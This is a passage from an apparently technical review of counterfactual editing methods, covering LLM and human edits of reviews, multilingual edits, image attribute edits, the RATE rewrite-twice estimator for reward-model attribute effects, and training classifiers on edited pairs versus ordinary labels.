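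T5 did better than ChatGPT despite being far smaller. It was trained on edits by CEBaB's own editors, so it may have learned what they meant by "food" or "service". It may also have picked up their phrasing, which would lower its error without making its edits any cleaner. The result is therefore consistent with the suspicion that edits score better on CEBaB when they resemble its editors' work. A useful comparison would be the distance between two people's edits of the same review, which someone could calculate from CEBaB's repeated edits.

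Gat and colleagues also prove that estimates from approximate edits will, on average, put the effects of two concepts in the right order. They assume that the editor's errors average out to zero. This assumption would hold if ChatGPT's edits were sometimes a little too harsh and sometimes a little too mild, but not if every edit that criticized the food also made the review longer.

With instructions only, averaging ten of ChatGPT's edits reduced its error by about a tenth, from 0.32 to 0.29 in the table. This small reduction suggests that random variation between attempts did not cause most of the error. The remaining error must come from patterns that all ten edits share, from the human reference (a single edit with its own peculiarities), or from both, and averaging more machine edits would not remove error from either source.

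Gat and colleagues then built a second benchmark from tweets about subjects such as abortion and feminism, with GPT-4 writing the reference edits. ChatGPT's edits again had a lower average error than matching (0.39 compared with 0.59). This is weaker evidence, as they partly concede, because a language model also wrote the reference edits, and two models from the same company may well edit in similar ways.

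When the concept is a kind of person, a language model's edits can be stereotyped. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make one tweet "sound as if a teenage female wrote it", and the result begins "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". In the farmer version, the writer calls her stepmother "ma" and is "out in the fields". A rating model's response to such a pair reflects GPT-4's stereotype of teenagers or farmers, and may be quite different from its response to tweets that teenagers and farmers actually write.

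### Six languages

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, tests machine edits in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. It uses three open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 27 billion and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. For natural language inference, the models edit the premise to change its relation to the hypothesis. For topic classification, they edit a sentence to move it from one of seven topics to another.

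The model is prompted to find the words that determine the current label, choose replacements that fit the new label, and substitute them. The prompt's example for topics turns "The athlete set a new record in the marathon" into "The patient showed improvement in the rehabilitation". This changes the topic from sports to health but keeps little except the grammar. Changing a sentence's topic changes most of its content, so a pair like this can't isolate the topic the way the lobster review isolates the food.

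The researchers compared editing directly in each language with editing in English and then translating the result. The table shows the average flip rates of the three models and the accuracy of the multilingual BERT classifier used to measure the flips.

| Language | Inference: direct | Inference: translated | Classifier accuracy | Topic: direct | Topic: translated | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
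| English | 47% | – | 82% | 89% | – | 88% |
| Spanish | 45% | 46% | 75% | 79% | 85% | 87% |
| German | 42% | 45% | 72% | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Arabic | 40% | 44% | 65% | 89% | 88% | 38% |
| Hindi | 39% | 43% | 60% | 85% | 88% | 78% |
| Swahili | 36% | 44% | 52% | 88% | 88% | 70% |

Logical relations were much harder to change than topics, and the average flip rate for inference was below half in every language. The prompt may be part of the reason. In its only worked example for inference, "A woman is talking to a man" is wrongly labeled as implying a hypothesis about a brown-haired woman and a man with a backpack. The premise mentions neither hair nor a backpack, so the relation was already neutral before the edit that was supposed to make it neutral.

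Larger models were not consistently better. In English, Llama had the highest flip rate for inference, 51%, but the lowest for topics, 87%. Qwen, the smallest model, reached 92% for topics and kept its edits closer to the originals.

The flip rates count changes in the classifier's prediction, so they don't show how often an edit succeeded. In Arabic, 89% of the direct topic edits changed the prediction, but the classifier correctly identifies the topic of only 38% of ordinary Arabic sentences. The prompt also gives the classifier's prediction as the original topic, so the editing model started with the wrong topic for most Arabic sentences. The researchers themselves found that topic edits often changed the prediction without changing the true topic.

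Translation raised the flip rate in most cases but made the pairs less minimal. An editor working in German can copy the words it doesn't need to change, whereas a translator writes the whole sentence again. Translated edits were on average about 15% less similar to the original than direct edits.

For inference, the similarity of Gemma's Swahili edits fell from 0.87 when it edited directly to 0.36 when it translated from English. Yet its English edits had a similarity of 0.85, and native speakers gave a small sample of its Swahili translations 83.5 out of 100 for keeping the meaning. A good translation of a slightly changed sentence should still resemble the original, so the drop probably comes more from how the encoder handles Swahili than from the edits.

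### What goes wrong

Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, had already identified three kinds of error in English edits. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* describes four across its languages:

- *Copying*: the model returns the original unchanged. This happened in 6.7% of topic edits and 2.1% of inference edits.
- *Negation*: the model adds a word such as "not" and keeps nearly everything else, which often fails to produce the new label.
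- *Inconsistency*: the new text contradicts itself, for instance by stating both that an event took place and that someone had prohibited it.
- *Language confusion*: the model answers in the wrong language, usually English. This mainly affected languages with less training data, such as Arabic and Swahili.

Negation and inconsistency are separate categories, but a negation can cause an inconsistency. Suppose a review reads "The chef cooked the lobster perfectly, and we ordered a second one". Adding "didn't" gives "The chef didn't cook the lobster perfectly, and we ordered a second one". The criticism is mild, and the second order now needs an explanation. A careful editor would also change the second half, perhaps to "and we sent it back".

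The main error analysis gives rates only for copying and language confusion, which a program can detect. Negation and inconsistency do more damage to a dataset meant to define a concept. A copied text is easy to discard, but a text with a stray "not" looks like a successful edit. A concept vector built from many such pairs may partly represent the word "not".

### Which concepts models change reliably

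Sentiment is the safest attribute to have a language model edit. Nguyen and colleagues compared edits by several language models with human edits and found that the models wrote fluently and had less trouble with sentiment than with natural language inference. The models' main weakness was changing more than necessary. Language models also seem to edit a single aspect of a short review well, judging by ChatGPT's results on CEBaB, though the models there had only a few sentences to search for the aspect.

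Language models edit logical relations less reliably, and relations between named things less reliably still. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) covers four tasks and reports satisfactory edits in most cases, but not for relation extraction, where a system identifies how two named people, places or organizations are connected. Models tended not to account for which relations the names allow. For example, an editor can't turn "was born in Lyon" into a statement about someone's employer without replacing Lyon, because Lyon is a city, not a company.

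Studies disagree about whether machine edits are as good as human ones as training data, and the results depend on the task, the filter and who wrote the test. Nguyen and colleagues found that human edits worked much better. Howard and colleagues, working on sentiment, found that their machine edits did better than human edits on most tests with other kinds of text, such as product reviews and tweets. Human edits did better when the test texts were also human edits, perhaps because people's edits resemble one another. Wen and colleagues report that machine edits did as well as human edits or better, but they kept only the edits that their classifier accepted.

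A language model used as the filter can be swayed by the label it is shown. When Nguyen and colleagues gave models edits with wrong labels, the models strongly tended to agree with those labels, although GPT-4 did so less. A model that checks edits should therefore judge the text without being told what the edit was meant to do.

Most of these measurements describe models from 2022 to 2024, and the editors in the 2026 multilingual study were well behind the frontier, so current models may edit much better. Some indirect evidence suggests that they still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares models' answers to a prompt and to a negated version of it. Even GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated their original answer. Answering a prompt isn't the same as editing a text, so this doesn't show how often these models would leave a contradiction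 in a review. But a model that adds "not" to a text has to work out what else must change, and these results are a reason to check that it made those other changes.

### Editing images

Changing one attribute alone is often harder in a photograph than in a text. A language model editing a text can copy the words that should stay the same, while an image generator usually redraws the whole picture. Many visual attributes also have no single location. Gender, for example, affects most of a face.

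Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use a blond-hair classifier to illustrate the problem. It was trained on portraits of celebrities, in which blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup. Some fast editing methods take the network's internal representation of a portrait and move it directly towards what the classifier labels "blond". That direction includes everything the classifier has learned to associate with blond hair, so the person's gender may change along with the hair. Other methods adjust the image in many small steps, which is slow and sometimes adds noise that changes the classifier's output without visibly changing the hair.

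Bender and colleagues start from a large pretrained vision network, which turns an image into a vector z. They also have a dictionary of directions, each meant to stand for one visual attribute. To edit attribute k, they move the vector along that direction only:

z′ = z + δₖvₖ

Here vₖ is the direction and δₖ is the distance. A generator then draws a picture from z′, using information recovered from the original to reproduce the details that the edit shouldn't affect. They report that this method is up to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier one, and that its edits are at least as good on the three datasets they used to compare quality.

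How cleanly the attributes separate depends on the dictionary. One version learns its directions from annotated images, in which the labels for blond hair and gender are correlated. The method forces the directions to be at right angles, which should help separate the two attributes, but the network may not store them that way. Other versions find directions without annotations, so someone has to work out what each direction means.

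Bender and colleagues studied a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, and found that it relied on a direction automatically named "tracks". Pictures before and after the edit showed that the direction stood for a central view down a track receding into the distance, rather than for rails in general. After they corrected the classifier's reliance on it, average accuracy across the combinations of car type and track view rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

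Here the direction came first and people inferred its meaning from the pictures, whereas an editor of restaurant reviews starts with a concept and writes a pair to match it. Edits that start from a direction can uncover a shortcut that nobody had thought to look for, but using them to test the same network for a human concept would be circular.

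## Detecting and correcting unintended changes

People checking an edited review usually keep the edit if the review's opinion of the food has changed. This check misses changes to the review's length, spelling or opinion of the waiter. It can even favour careless edits, because rewriting a positive review to criticize everything is sure to change its opinion of the food.

Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026) measured this trade-off, mainly on laptop reviews, in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Their system, CAVE-ABSA, rewrites only the words that express an opinion of one aspect, such as the battery. It keeps an edit if the result passes six checks: the target opinion flips, the other opinions stay the same, the overall meaning stays similar, the edit is small, the sentence is fluent, and it contains no contradictions such as "the trackpad is poor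 and smooth".

| Version | Target opinion flipped | All other opinions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 84.8% | 64.2% |
| Full system | 92.4% | 91.1% |
| Full system without the check on other opinions | 94.1% | 69.6% |
| Full system, but rewriting the whole sentence | 86.7% | 77.9% |

Dropping the check on the other opinions raised the flip rate, so choosing by flip rate alone would have favored the worse system. The last row suggests that limiting where the editor may write also helps. The percentages come from a classifier's predictions instead of readers' labels, so they include the classifier's mistakes.

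### Labels for the other attributes

The most direct way to detect unintended changes is to label the other attributes before and after the edit, as CEBaB's annotators did for service, ambiance and noise. This method covers only the labeled attributes, and it depends on annotators noticing the same changes.

Annotators often disagree about whether an edit preserved the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), language models polished claims in academic text under instructions to preserve the meaning. Annotators judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the original, compared with 74.5% when the instruction was to impress reviewers. But their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two annotators who each accepted 82% of the rewrites at random would agree on about 70% of them, and a kappa of 0.25 raises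 that to about 78%. Labels like these can show that a dataset has a problem, but they don't reliably identify which pairs to discard.

### Telling revisions from originals

Another test, which needs no list of attributes, is to train a model to tell originals from revisions. Kaushik and colleagues did this because they worried that a classifier trained on both would learn to recognize which was which and treat them differently. On film reviews, where guessing scores 50%, BERT was right 77.3% of the time. Two simpler models that rely on word counts, naive Bayes and a support vector machine, scored 69.2% and 67.4%.

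The edited sentence pairs for natural language inference were much harder to recognize. Each original had two revisions, so always answering "revised" would score 66.7%. BERT scored 64.8% when editors changed the premise and 69.7% when they changed the hypothesis.

Even perfect edits can be recognizable, so the 77.3% can't be treated as a measure of off-target change. In the imaginary collection described earlier, three quarters of the horror reviews are negative and three quarters of the romance reviews are positive. If editors reverse every verdict and change nothing else, three quarters of the revised horror reviews will be positive. A classifier that guesses that negative horror reviews are originals and positive ones are revisions will then be right 75% of the time.

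The simpler models' scores are better evidence of editors' habits. These models mostly add up evidence from separate words, so they can't easily use a combination of genre and verdict. Their scores of 67% to 69% suggest that the revisions also differ from the originals in wording, perhaps because editors used "great" and "bad" so often.

The test can also miss off-target changes. Suppose opinions of food and service usually agree in the original reviews, and an editor who reverses one always reverses the other. The opinions will then usually agree in the revisions too, so a classifier might find no difference between the two collections even though every pair contains an off-target change.

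### Reversing the edit

Reber and colleagues tested edits by reversing them. They had GPT-4o change the sentiment of chatbot answers and then change it back, and they scored every version with a reward model called ArmoRM. If the edits had changed only the sentiment, the distribution of scores should have returned to the original. It didn't, so the edits must have changed something else that affects the scores.

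In one of their examples, a chatbot had asked a user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. When GPT-4o was told to make this reply positive, it explained what Task Rabbit is, beginning with "Certainly!" When it made the reply negative again, it kept the explanation. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, then fell only to 0.094.

However, some unintended changes disappear when the edit is reversed. Another answer listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do, and the negative version listed what it "is unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o restored the positive version. The edit reversed a factual claim, so the drop in score may have had little to do with sentiment, even though the edit looks almost perfect by this test.

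### Rewriting twice

Some researchers accept such flaws. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal textual counterfactuals intractable and approximates them with language models' rewrites, which it acknowledges are imperfect. These rewrites may be good enough for training data, but not for measuring an effect if they all share a flaw.

Reber and colleagues therefore turned the reversal into a correction, which they call RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator). Let Re(y, w) be the editor's rewrite of text y with the target attribute set to w, and let y(w) be the ideal version in which nothing else has changed. The error that the rewrite introduces into the score R is

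ε_w = R(Re(y, w)) − R(y(w))

Nobody can calculate this error directly, because nobody has y(w). But it is possible to work out where it ends up. The *single-rewrite estimator* compares each original with one rewrite. For a text that has the attribute, this gives

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) = effect − ε₀

and for a text that lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) = effect + ε₁

RATE replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite. For a text that has the attribute, the estimate becomes

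R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) = effect + ε₁′ − ε₀

where ε₁′ is the error in the score of the twice-rewritten text. Texts that lack the attribute get the mirror image of this. The editor has now processed both texts in the comparison, so if it introduces the same error on average each time, the errors cancel.

The earlier typo example shows the difference. The scorer deducts 2 points from 5 for typos and ignores sentiment, so the true effect of sentiment is 0. Typos appear in 80% of the negative texts and 20% of the positive ones. Suppose the editor always corrects typos. The positive texts average 4.6 and their negative rewrites average 5, so a single rewrite gives an estimate of 4.6 − 5 = −0.4. The negative texts average 3.4 and their positive rewrites average 5, which gives 5 − 3.4 = 1.6. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the single-rewrite estimate is (1.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6, half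 the error of comparing labelled texts, which gives 4.6 − 3.4 = 1.2. Rewriting twice compares one corrected text with another, so both score 5 and the estimate is 0.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average, and that its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n texts, if two assumptions hold:

- *The direction of the edit doesn't matter.* The attributes that the editor may disturb, ξ, end up with the same distribution whether it adds or removes the target attribute.
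- *The score is additive.* It is the sum of one part that depends on the target attribute W and the untouched attributes Z, and another part that depends only on ξ. In symbols, R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ).

Under the direction assumption, R₂ has the same average in both rewrites, so subtracting one score from the other leaves, on average, R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z). Because the scores are additive, this is also the effect in the original text, typos included. The theorem holds for the average effect and for the separate effects of removing and adding the attribute. It also requires bounded scores and independently sampled texts, some with the attribute and some without. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They see the theorem as showing only that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate in some situations.

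Small changes to the typo example show what happens when an assumption fails. Each row uses equal numbers of positive and negative texts.

| Scorer and editor | True effect | Comparing labels | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment ignored; editor corrects all typos | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sentiment ignored; editor corrects half of the texts with typos, chosen at random each time | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
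| Sentiment ignored; editor corrects all typos but adds new ones to 30% of negative rewrites | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sentiment worth 1 point, but only in texts without typos; editor corrects all typos | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

RATE is still biased with the editor in the second row, even though that editor treats both directions alike. The formal version of the direction assumption also requires that the state of ξ after a rewrite not depend on its state before. An editor that corrects only half of the texts breaks this condition, because the second rewrite is cleaner than the first.

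In the third row, the editor might be imitating people who complain in a hurry. Its negative rewrites average 4.4 and its positive ones 5, so a scorer that ignores sentiment seems to reward positive sentiment by 0.6. Language models may well edit differently depending on the direction of the change. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, cites reports that their text tends to be more positive in tone than human writing. An editor with that tendency may make the rest of a review more positive when it adds praise for one aspect, but leave the rest alone when it criticizes the same aspect.

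In the last row, the effects of sentiment and typos are not additive. The editor removes every typo, so RATE measures the effect of sentiment in clean texts, where it is one point. But most of the negative originals have typos, and sentiment has no effect in texts with typos.

Rewriting twice can increase the error. If half the texts of each kind had typos, the editor in the third row would produce a single-rewrite estimate of 0.3 and a double-rewrite estimate of 0.6. Comparing labels would give the correct answer, 0, because typos and sentiment would be uncorrelated.

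### Testing RATE

To test RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should hardly matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did and scored the texts with the reward model FsfairX. When GPT-4o rewrote the reviews to change how they started, it also corrected the typos without being asked. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did its second, which started with a vowel again. For this review, the single-rewrite estimate is −2.0 and RATE's is 0.

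RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the other two estimates became increasingly negative. This is a favourable test for RATE, because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it edits, as the direction assumption requires.

Their next experiment measured the effect of length on DistilBERT, a sentiment classifier that should respond little to length. They built 11 datasets of about 9,100 film reviews each, in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. The datasets ranged from one where half the positive reviews and half the negative ones were long to one where every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The effect estimated by comparing labels changed greatly as the correlation grew. Both rewriting methods gave effects close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards while RATE's stayed constant.

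A similar experiment used 5,148 chatbot answers with human ratings, ArmoRM as the scorer and helpfulness as the target attribute. The true effect was unknown, but it shouldn't have changed as the researchers made helpfulness and complexity more correlated. The estimate from labels increased, while the estimates from the two rewriting methods changed much less, and RATE's changed the least.

Reber and colleagues suggest using this kind of test to check whether an editor's errors cancel. It would detect the problem with the editor in the second row of the table, because RATE's estimate there changes with the share of typos in the originals. But a constant estimate can still be wrong. The test would miss the problems in the last two rows, where RATE would give 0.6 and 1.0 whatever the originals looked like.

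They then applied RATE to several leading reward models. Comparing labels gave much larger estimates than RATE did for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The company NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for long answers. RATE's estimates suggest that this reduced the preference for long answers less than comparing labels implies, and may have made the model penalize complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artifact of how people measured it.

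An answer about the history of video games shows how such an artifact can arise. The original was short, informal and almost entirely in lower case, and it scored 0.117 with ArmoRM. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155. Comparing only these two texts suggests that the extra length adds 0.038. When GPT-4o shortened the longer version again, the text kept its tidier style and scored 0.147. The RATE estimate of the effect of length is therefore only 0.007.

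The gap between the two methods shows that the choice of method can change the conclusion, but it doesn't prove that RATE is right, because no one knows the true effects in these real models. The correction is also cheap, at about $60 for both rounds of rewriting on 25,000 film reviews.

### Control rewrites

Another way to separate an edit from its side effects is to compare it with a control. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use rewrites to find how attributes such as verbosity and confidence appear in a model's activations, in order to make reward models less sensitive to them. For verbosity and for emojis and exclamation marks, they subtract the activation change caused by a matched control rewrite from the change caused by the intended rewrite. This cancels the changes that the two rewrites share, as in RATE. They also train one extra coordinate to absorb changes shared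 by different kinds of rewrite, and leave it out when they correct the reward model.

The results were checked in two ways that would be useful elsewhere. The first check is whether lengthening and shortening a response move the activations by similar amounts in opposite directions, as they should. A large difference would suggest that the editor's side effects depend on whether it is lengthening or shortening, which RATE can't correct. The second check compares the activation direction found from rewrites with the one found from natural differences between responses. Agreement is reassuring but isn't proof, because the editor may change attributes together that also vary together in ordinary text.

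*VoirDire* shows how much collecting more pairs can help. It uses program-checked rewrites that should change only an answer's presentation, to find out which of these changes affect the grades. Shin and Sala, who developed the method, prove a limit on the error in the estimated pattern of sensitivity:

error ≤ 2 × (systematic error + sampling error) / strength of the true signal

Adding more pairs reduces the sampling error but not the systematic error, which in their analysis includes judge noise. Adding pairs therefore helps little when the language models doing the grading respond weakly to presentation and the systematic error is relatively large.

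### Editors that inherit correlations

An editing model trained on data can also reproduce the correlations that the edits are supposed to remove. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* that generating counterfactual images gets harder as the attributes in the training data become more strongly confounded. If nearly every 7 in a set of handwritten digits is red, the generator has few blue 7s to learn from.

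Reddy and colleagues built a collection of digit images in which colour and digit had a correlation of 0.95, the digits 0 to 4 were always thin, and 5 to 9 were always thick. A standard conditional image generator, which draws pictures with requested attributes, failed to separate the confounded attributes. They then added generated images to the training data of a digit classifier and tested it on digits without these correlations.

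| Training data | Accuracy on digits without the correlations |
|---|---|
| Original images only | 46.4% |
| With images from the standard generator | 41.9% |
| With images from their own method | 65.6% |

Using the standard generator's images gave worse results than using no generated images. Reddy and colleagues' method trains a network to translate between two sets of pictures that differ in one attribute and share another. Two other networks penalize it if it fails to change the first attribute or if it changes the second.

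They also tried this on portraits of celebrities, where only about 4% of the men have blond hair. Giving men blond hair in 10,000 generated pictures raised a hair-colour classifier's accuracy on blond men from 70.6% to 79.6%. Without the penalties, accuracy rose only to 73.7%, so the penalties account for about two thirds of the gain. But they protect only attributes that someone has named and labelled. The experiments also all used strongly confounded data, so they are better evidence that strong confounding causes trouble than that editing gets steadily harder as confounding increases.

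Reddy and colleagues studied only images, but a language model could learn a similar correlation from reviews in which good food and good service go together. Suppose the model always makes the service match the food, and a scorer adds one point for good service and ignores food. Rewriting twice would then make food appear to have an effect of one point, because every version that praises the food also praises the service. If the two opinions matched in the original review, reversing the edit would restore its score. Labelling the service before and after the edit would reveal the problem.

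## Training classifiers on edited pairs and on ordinary labels

Whether a classifier learns a concept better from edited pairs than from ordinary labels depends on how much ordinary data the pairs replace. Adding 1,000 revisions to 1,000 originals doubles the data, so any improvement could come from quantity alone. Comparing those 2,000 texts with 2,000 unedited ones holds size constant. Comparing datasets that took the same money or working time to produce may mean comparing 2,000 texts in edited pairs with 20,000 unedited ones.

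### Film reviews at equal size

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on about 1,700 of their film reviews, on the revisions of those reviews, and on both. They tested the classifiers on 488 other reviews and their revisions. The table shows the accuracy of two of the classifiers. The Bi-LSTM is a small network that processes text in both directions and was trained only on these reviews. BERT had already been trained on a large amount of other text.

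| Training data | Bi-LSTM, originals | Bi-LSTM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 88.7% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

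The Bi-LSTM trained on originals did little better than guessing on revisions. It also did badly when trained on revisions and tested on originals, so training on revisions alone isn't a more reliable way to teach the concept. BERT trained on originals was only about five percentage points less accurate on revisions than on originals.

BERT trained on an even mix of original and revised reviews was slightly less accurate on original reviews than BERT trained on the same number of originals alone (88.5% compared with 90.2%), but much more accurate on revised ones. Even with 19,000 original reviews for training, its accuracy on revised reviews stayed well below that of the model trained on the mix. Adding 1,700 revised reviews to those 19,000 closed most of that gap without lowering accuracy on originals.

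Good scores on revisions are weak evidence because the same group of workers wrote the training and test revisions and tended to use the same words. Kaushik and colleagues therefore tested the 3,400-text classifiers on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews as well. Across five classifiers and these three datasets, training on pairs gave higher accuracy than training on originals in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was a classifier built on ELMo, an earlier pretrained network, which scored 78.4% on Amazon with pairs and 79.1% with originals.

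Those test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, which favours a classifier that leans towards the more common label. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with equal numbers of each. The table shows the results for BERT and naive Bayes, which only counts words.

| Test texts | Classifier | Pairs, 2019 | Originals, 2019 | Pairs, balanced test | Originals, balanced test |
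|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | BERT | 85.1% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Twitter | BERT | 82.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 72.6% |
| Yelp | BERT | 89.4% | 85.3% | 86.6% | 84.3% |
| Amazon | Naive Bayes | 82.6% | 66.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% |
| Twitter | Naive Bayes | 73.9% | 64.6% | 72.4% | 63.7% |
| Yelp | Naive Bayes | 89.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 82.3% |

Training on pairs still did better in every comparison, but the advantage for naive Bayes on Amazon fell from 15.7 points to 4.3, so the unequal test sets had probably exaggerated it. For BERT, the advantage on product and restaurant reviews was two to three points.

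### Why pairs might help

The 2020 paper explains the benefit with a simple linear model. Let x₁ be how favourable a review's wording is, x₂ its genre, y the label, and z a hidden factor that influences both x₁ and x₂:

x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃

Here a, b and c are constants, and the u terms are independent random noise. If x₁ is measured without error, a linear regression gives x₁ the weight a and genre the weight 0. Genre is correlated with the label, but it doesn't improve the prediction once the wording is known.

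Now suppose the regression sees x₁ only with some added measurement noise of variance v. If a, b, c and all the other variances equal 1, the paper's formulas reduce to

weight on wording = 3 / (3 + 2v)

weight on genre = v / (3 + 2v)

With v = 1, the weights are 0.6 on wording and 0.2 on genre. As v grows, the weight on wording approaches 0 and the weight on genre approaches 0.5. The regression uses genre to compensate for the imprecise measurement of wording, which helps prediction only where genre and verdict remain correlated.

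Although a computer reads the words of a review exactly, Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on few examples represents their meaning imperfectly, which has an effect similar to measurement noise. They also consider a version in which the reviewer's opinion causes the wording, instead of the wording causing the label. In that version, a classifier uses genre even without measurement noise, because the wording doesn't contain all the available information about the opinion.

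In edited pairs, each genre appears equally often with each verdict, so in both versions genre no longer predicts the label and its weight falls to 0, however noisy the wording is. This assumes that editors change only x₁, because any other change they habitually make, such as adding quotation marks, becomes a new predictor. The model also assumes unlimited data, so it ignores the disadvantage that 3,400 paired texts contain only 1,700 independent reviews.

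### Adding noise to the edited words

According to the linear model, extra noise in wording (x₁) should make a classifier rely more on genre (x₂) and do worse on other kinds of text, while extra noise in genre should do the opposite. Kaushik and colleagues could test this prediction. In the example with v = 1, adding noise of variance 1 to genre lowers its weight from 0.2 to 0.125 and raises the weight on wording from 0.6 to 0.625.

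They treated the words that editors had changed as x₁ and the remaining words as x₂. Then they replaced one group or the other with random words in the original training reviews and retrained the classifiers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they replaced the whole group.

| Classifier | Words replaced | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Edited words | about −11 | −28.7 |
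| Support vector machine | All other words | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited words | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All other words | −16.1 | −13.6 |

As predicted, replacing the edited words hurt performance far more on Yelp than on IMDb. Replacing the other words slightly improved the support vector machine on Yelp and made BERT worse, though by less than half as much as replacing the edited words did. The predicted pattern did not appear when the researchers chose the words automatically, by which ones a trained network attended to or responded to most.

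Editors seem to find the words whose meaning carries over to other kinds of text. Rewriting may not be necessary for this, because people who only highlighted the decisive words in another set of film reviews produced broadly similar results.

Kaushik and colleagues also tried four automatic methods for reversing a review's sentiment. BERT trained with these reversed reviews scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained with the same number of original reviews and 83.3% with human edits. Poor edits can therefore be worse training data than ordinary labeled reviews. The four methods date from 2017 to 2020, and better ones, such as NeuroCounterfactuals, have appeared since.

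### Language inference at equal size

The results for natural language inference are less favourable. Kaushik and colleagues compared training on 1,670 original sentence pairs and their 6,660 revisions with training on 8,300 original pairs. The unedited set therefore had five times as many independent examples, compared with twice as many for the film reviews. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

| Training data | Originals | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
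|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The large difference on revised premises comes from a known flaw in the original data. Crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, and their wording often reveals the label. A Bi-LSTM trained on 500,000 hypotheses without their premises scored 69.0%. With revised premises, the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so its wording is a less reliable clue. With training sets of equal size, training on edited rather than original data reduced a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy on original data from 60.2% to 44.0%. Always guessing the most common label scores 34.7%.

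Removing the shortcut did not make the classifier better on new text. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) trained RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT, on the same 8,300 edited and original examples, and separately on each of five random samples of 8,300 originals. It then tested the classifiers on MNLI, a dataset for the same task whose premises come from ten other sources. Training on the pairs gave no advantage over training on the same number of originals. It did help compared with training on the 1,700 originals alone, so that comparison by itself would have made the edits seem to improve generalization.

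Huang and colleagues suggest that the edited data lacks variety. It contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an equally large unedited set and 21,500 in the 1,700 originals. The linear model does not account for this disadvantage.

On most of Huang and colleagues' diagnostic tests, the two kinds of training data gave similar results. One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change any of the correct answers. On that test, training on the edited data gave worse results than even training on the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edited data strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction. This is plausible, because "no" is among the words that Kaushik's editors most often inserted when they turned an implied hypothesis into a contradicted one.

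MNLI may be a somewhat unfair test of pairs, though, because workers also wrote its hypotheses to fit assigned labels. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) found in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* that RoBERTa can score 62.0% on MNLI from hypotheses alone. A classifier that has learned not to use this shortcut loses some accuracy on MNLI. The lack of an advantage from pairs is therefore clear evidence that they don't help on similar benchmarks, but weaker evidence about text where the shortcut is absent. Pairs also gave no general advantage on another of the diagnostic sets, which experts wrote.

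### Sexist and hateful messages

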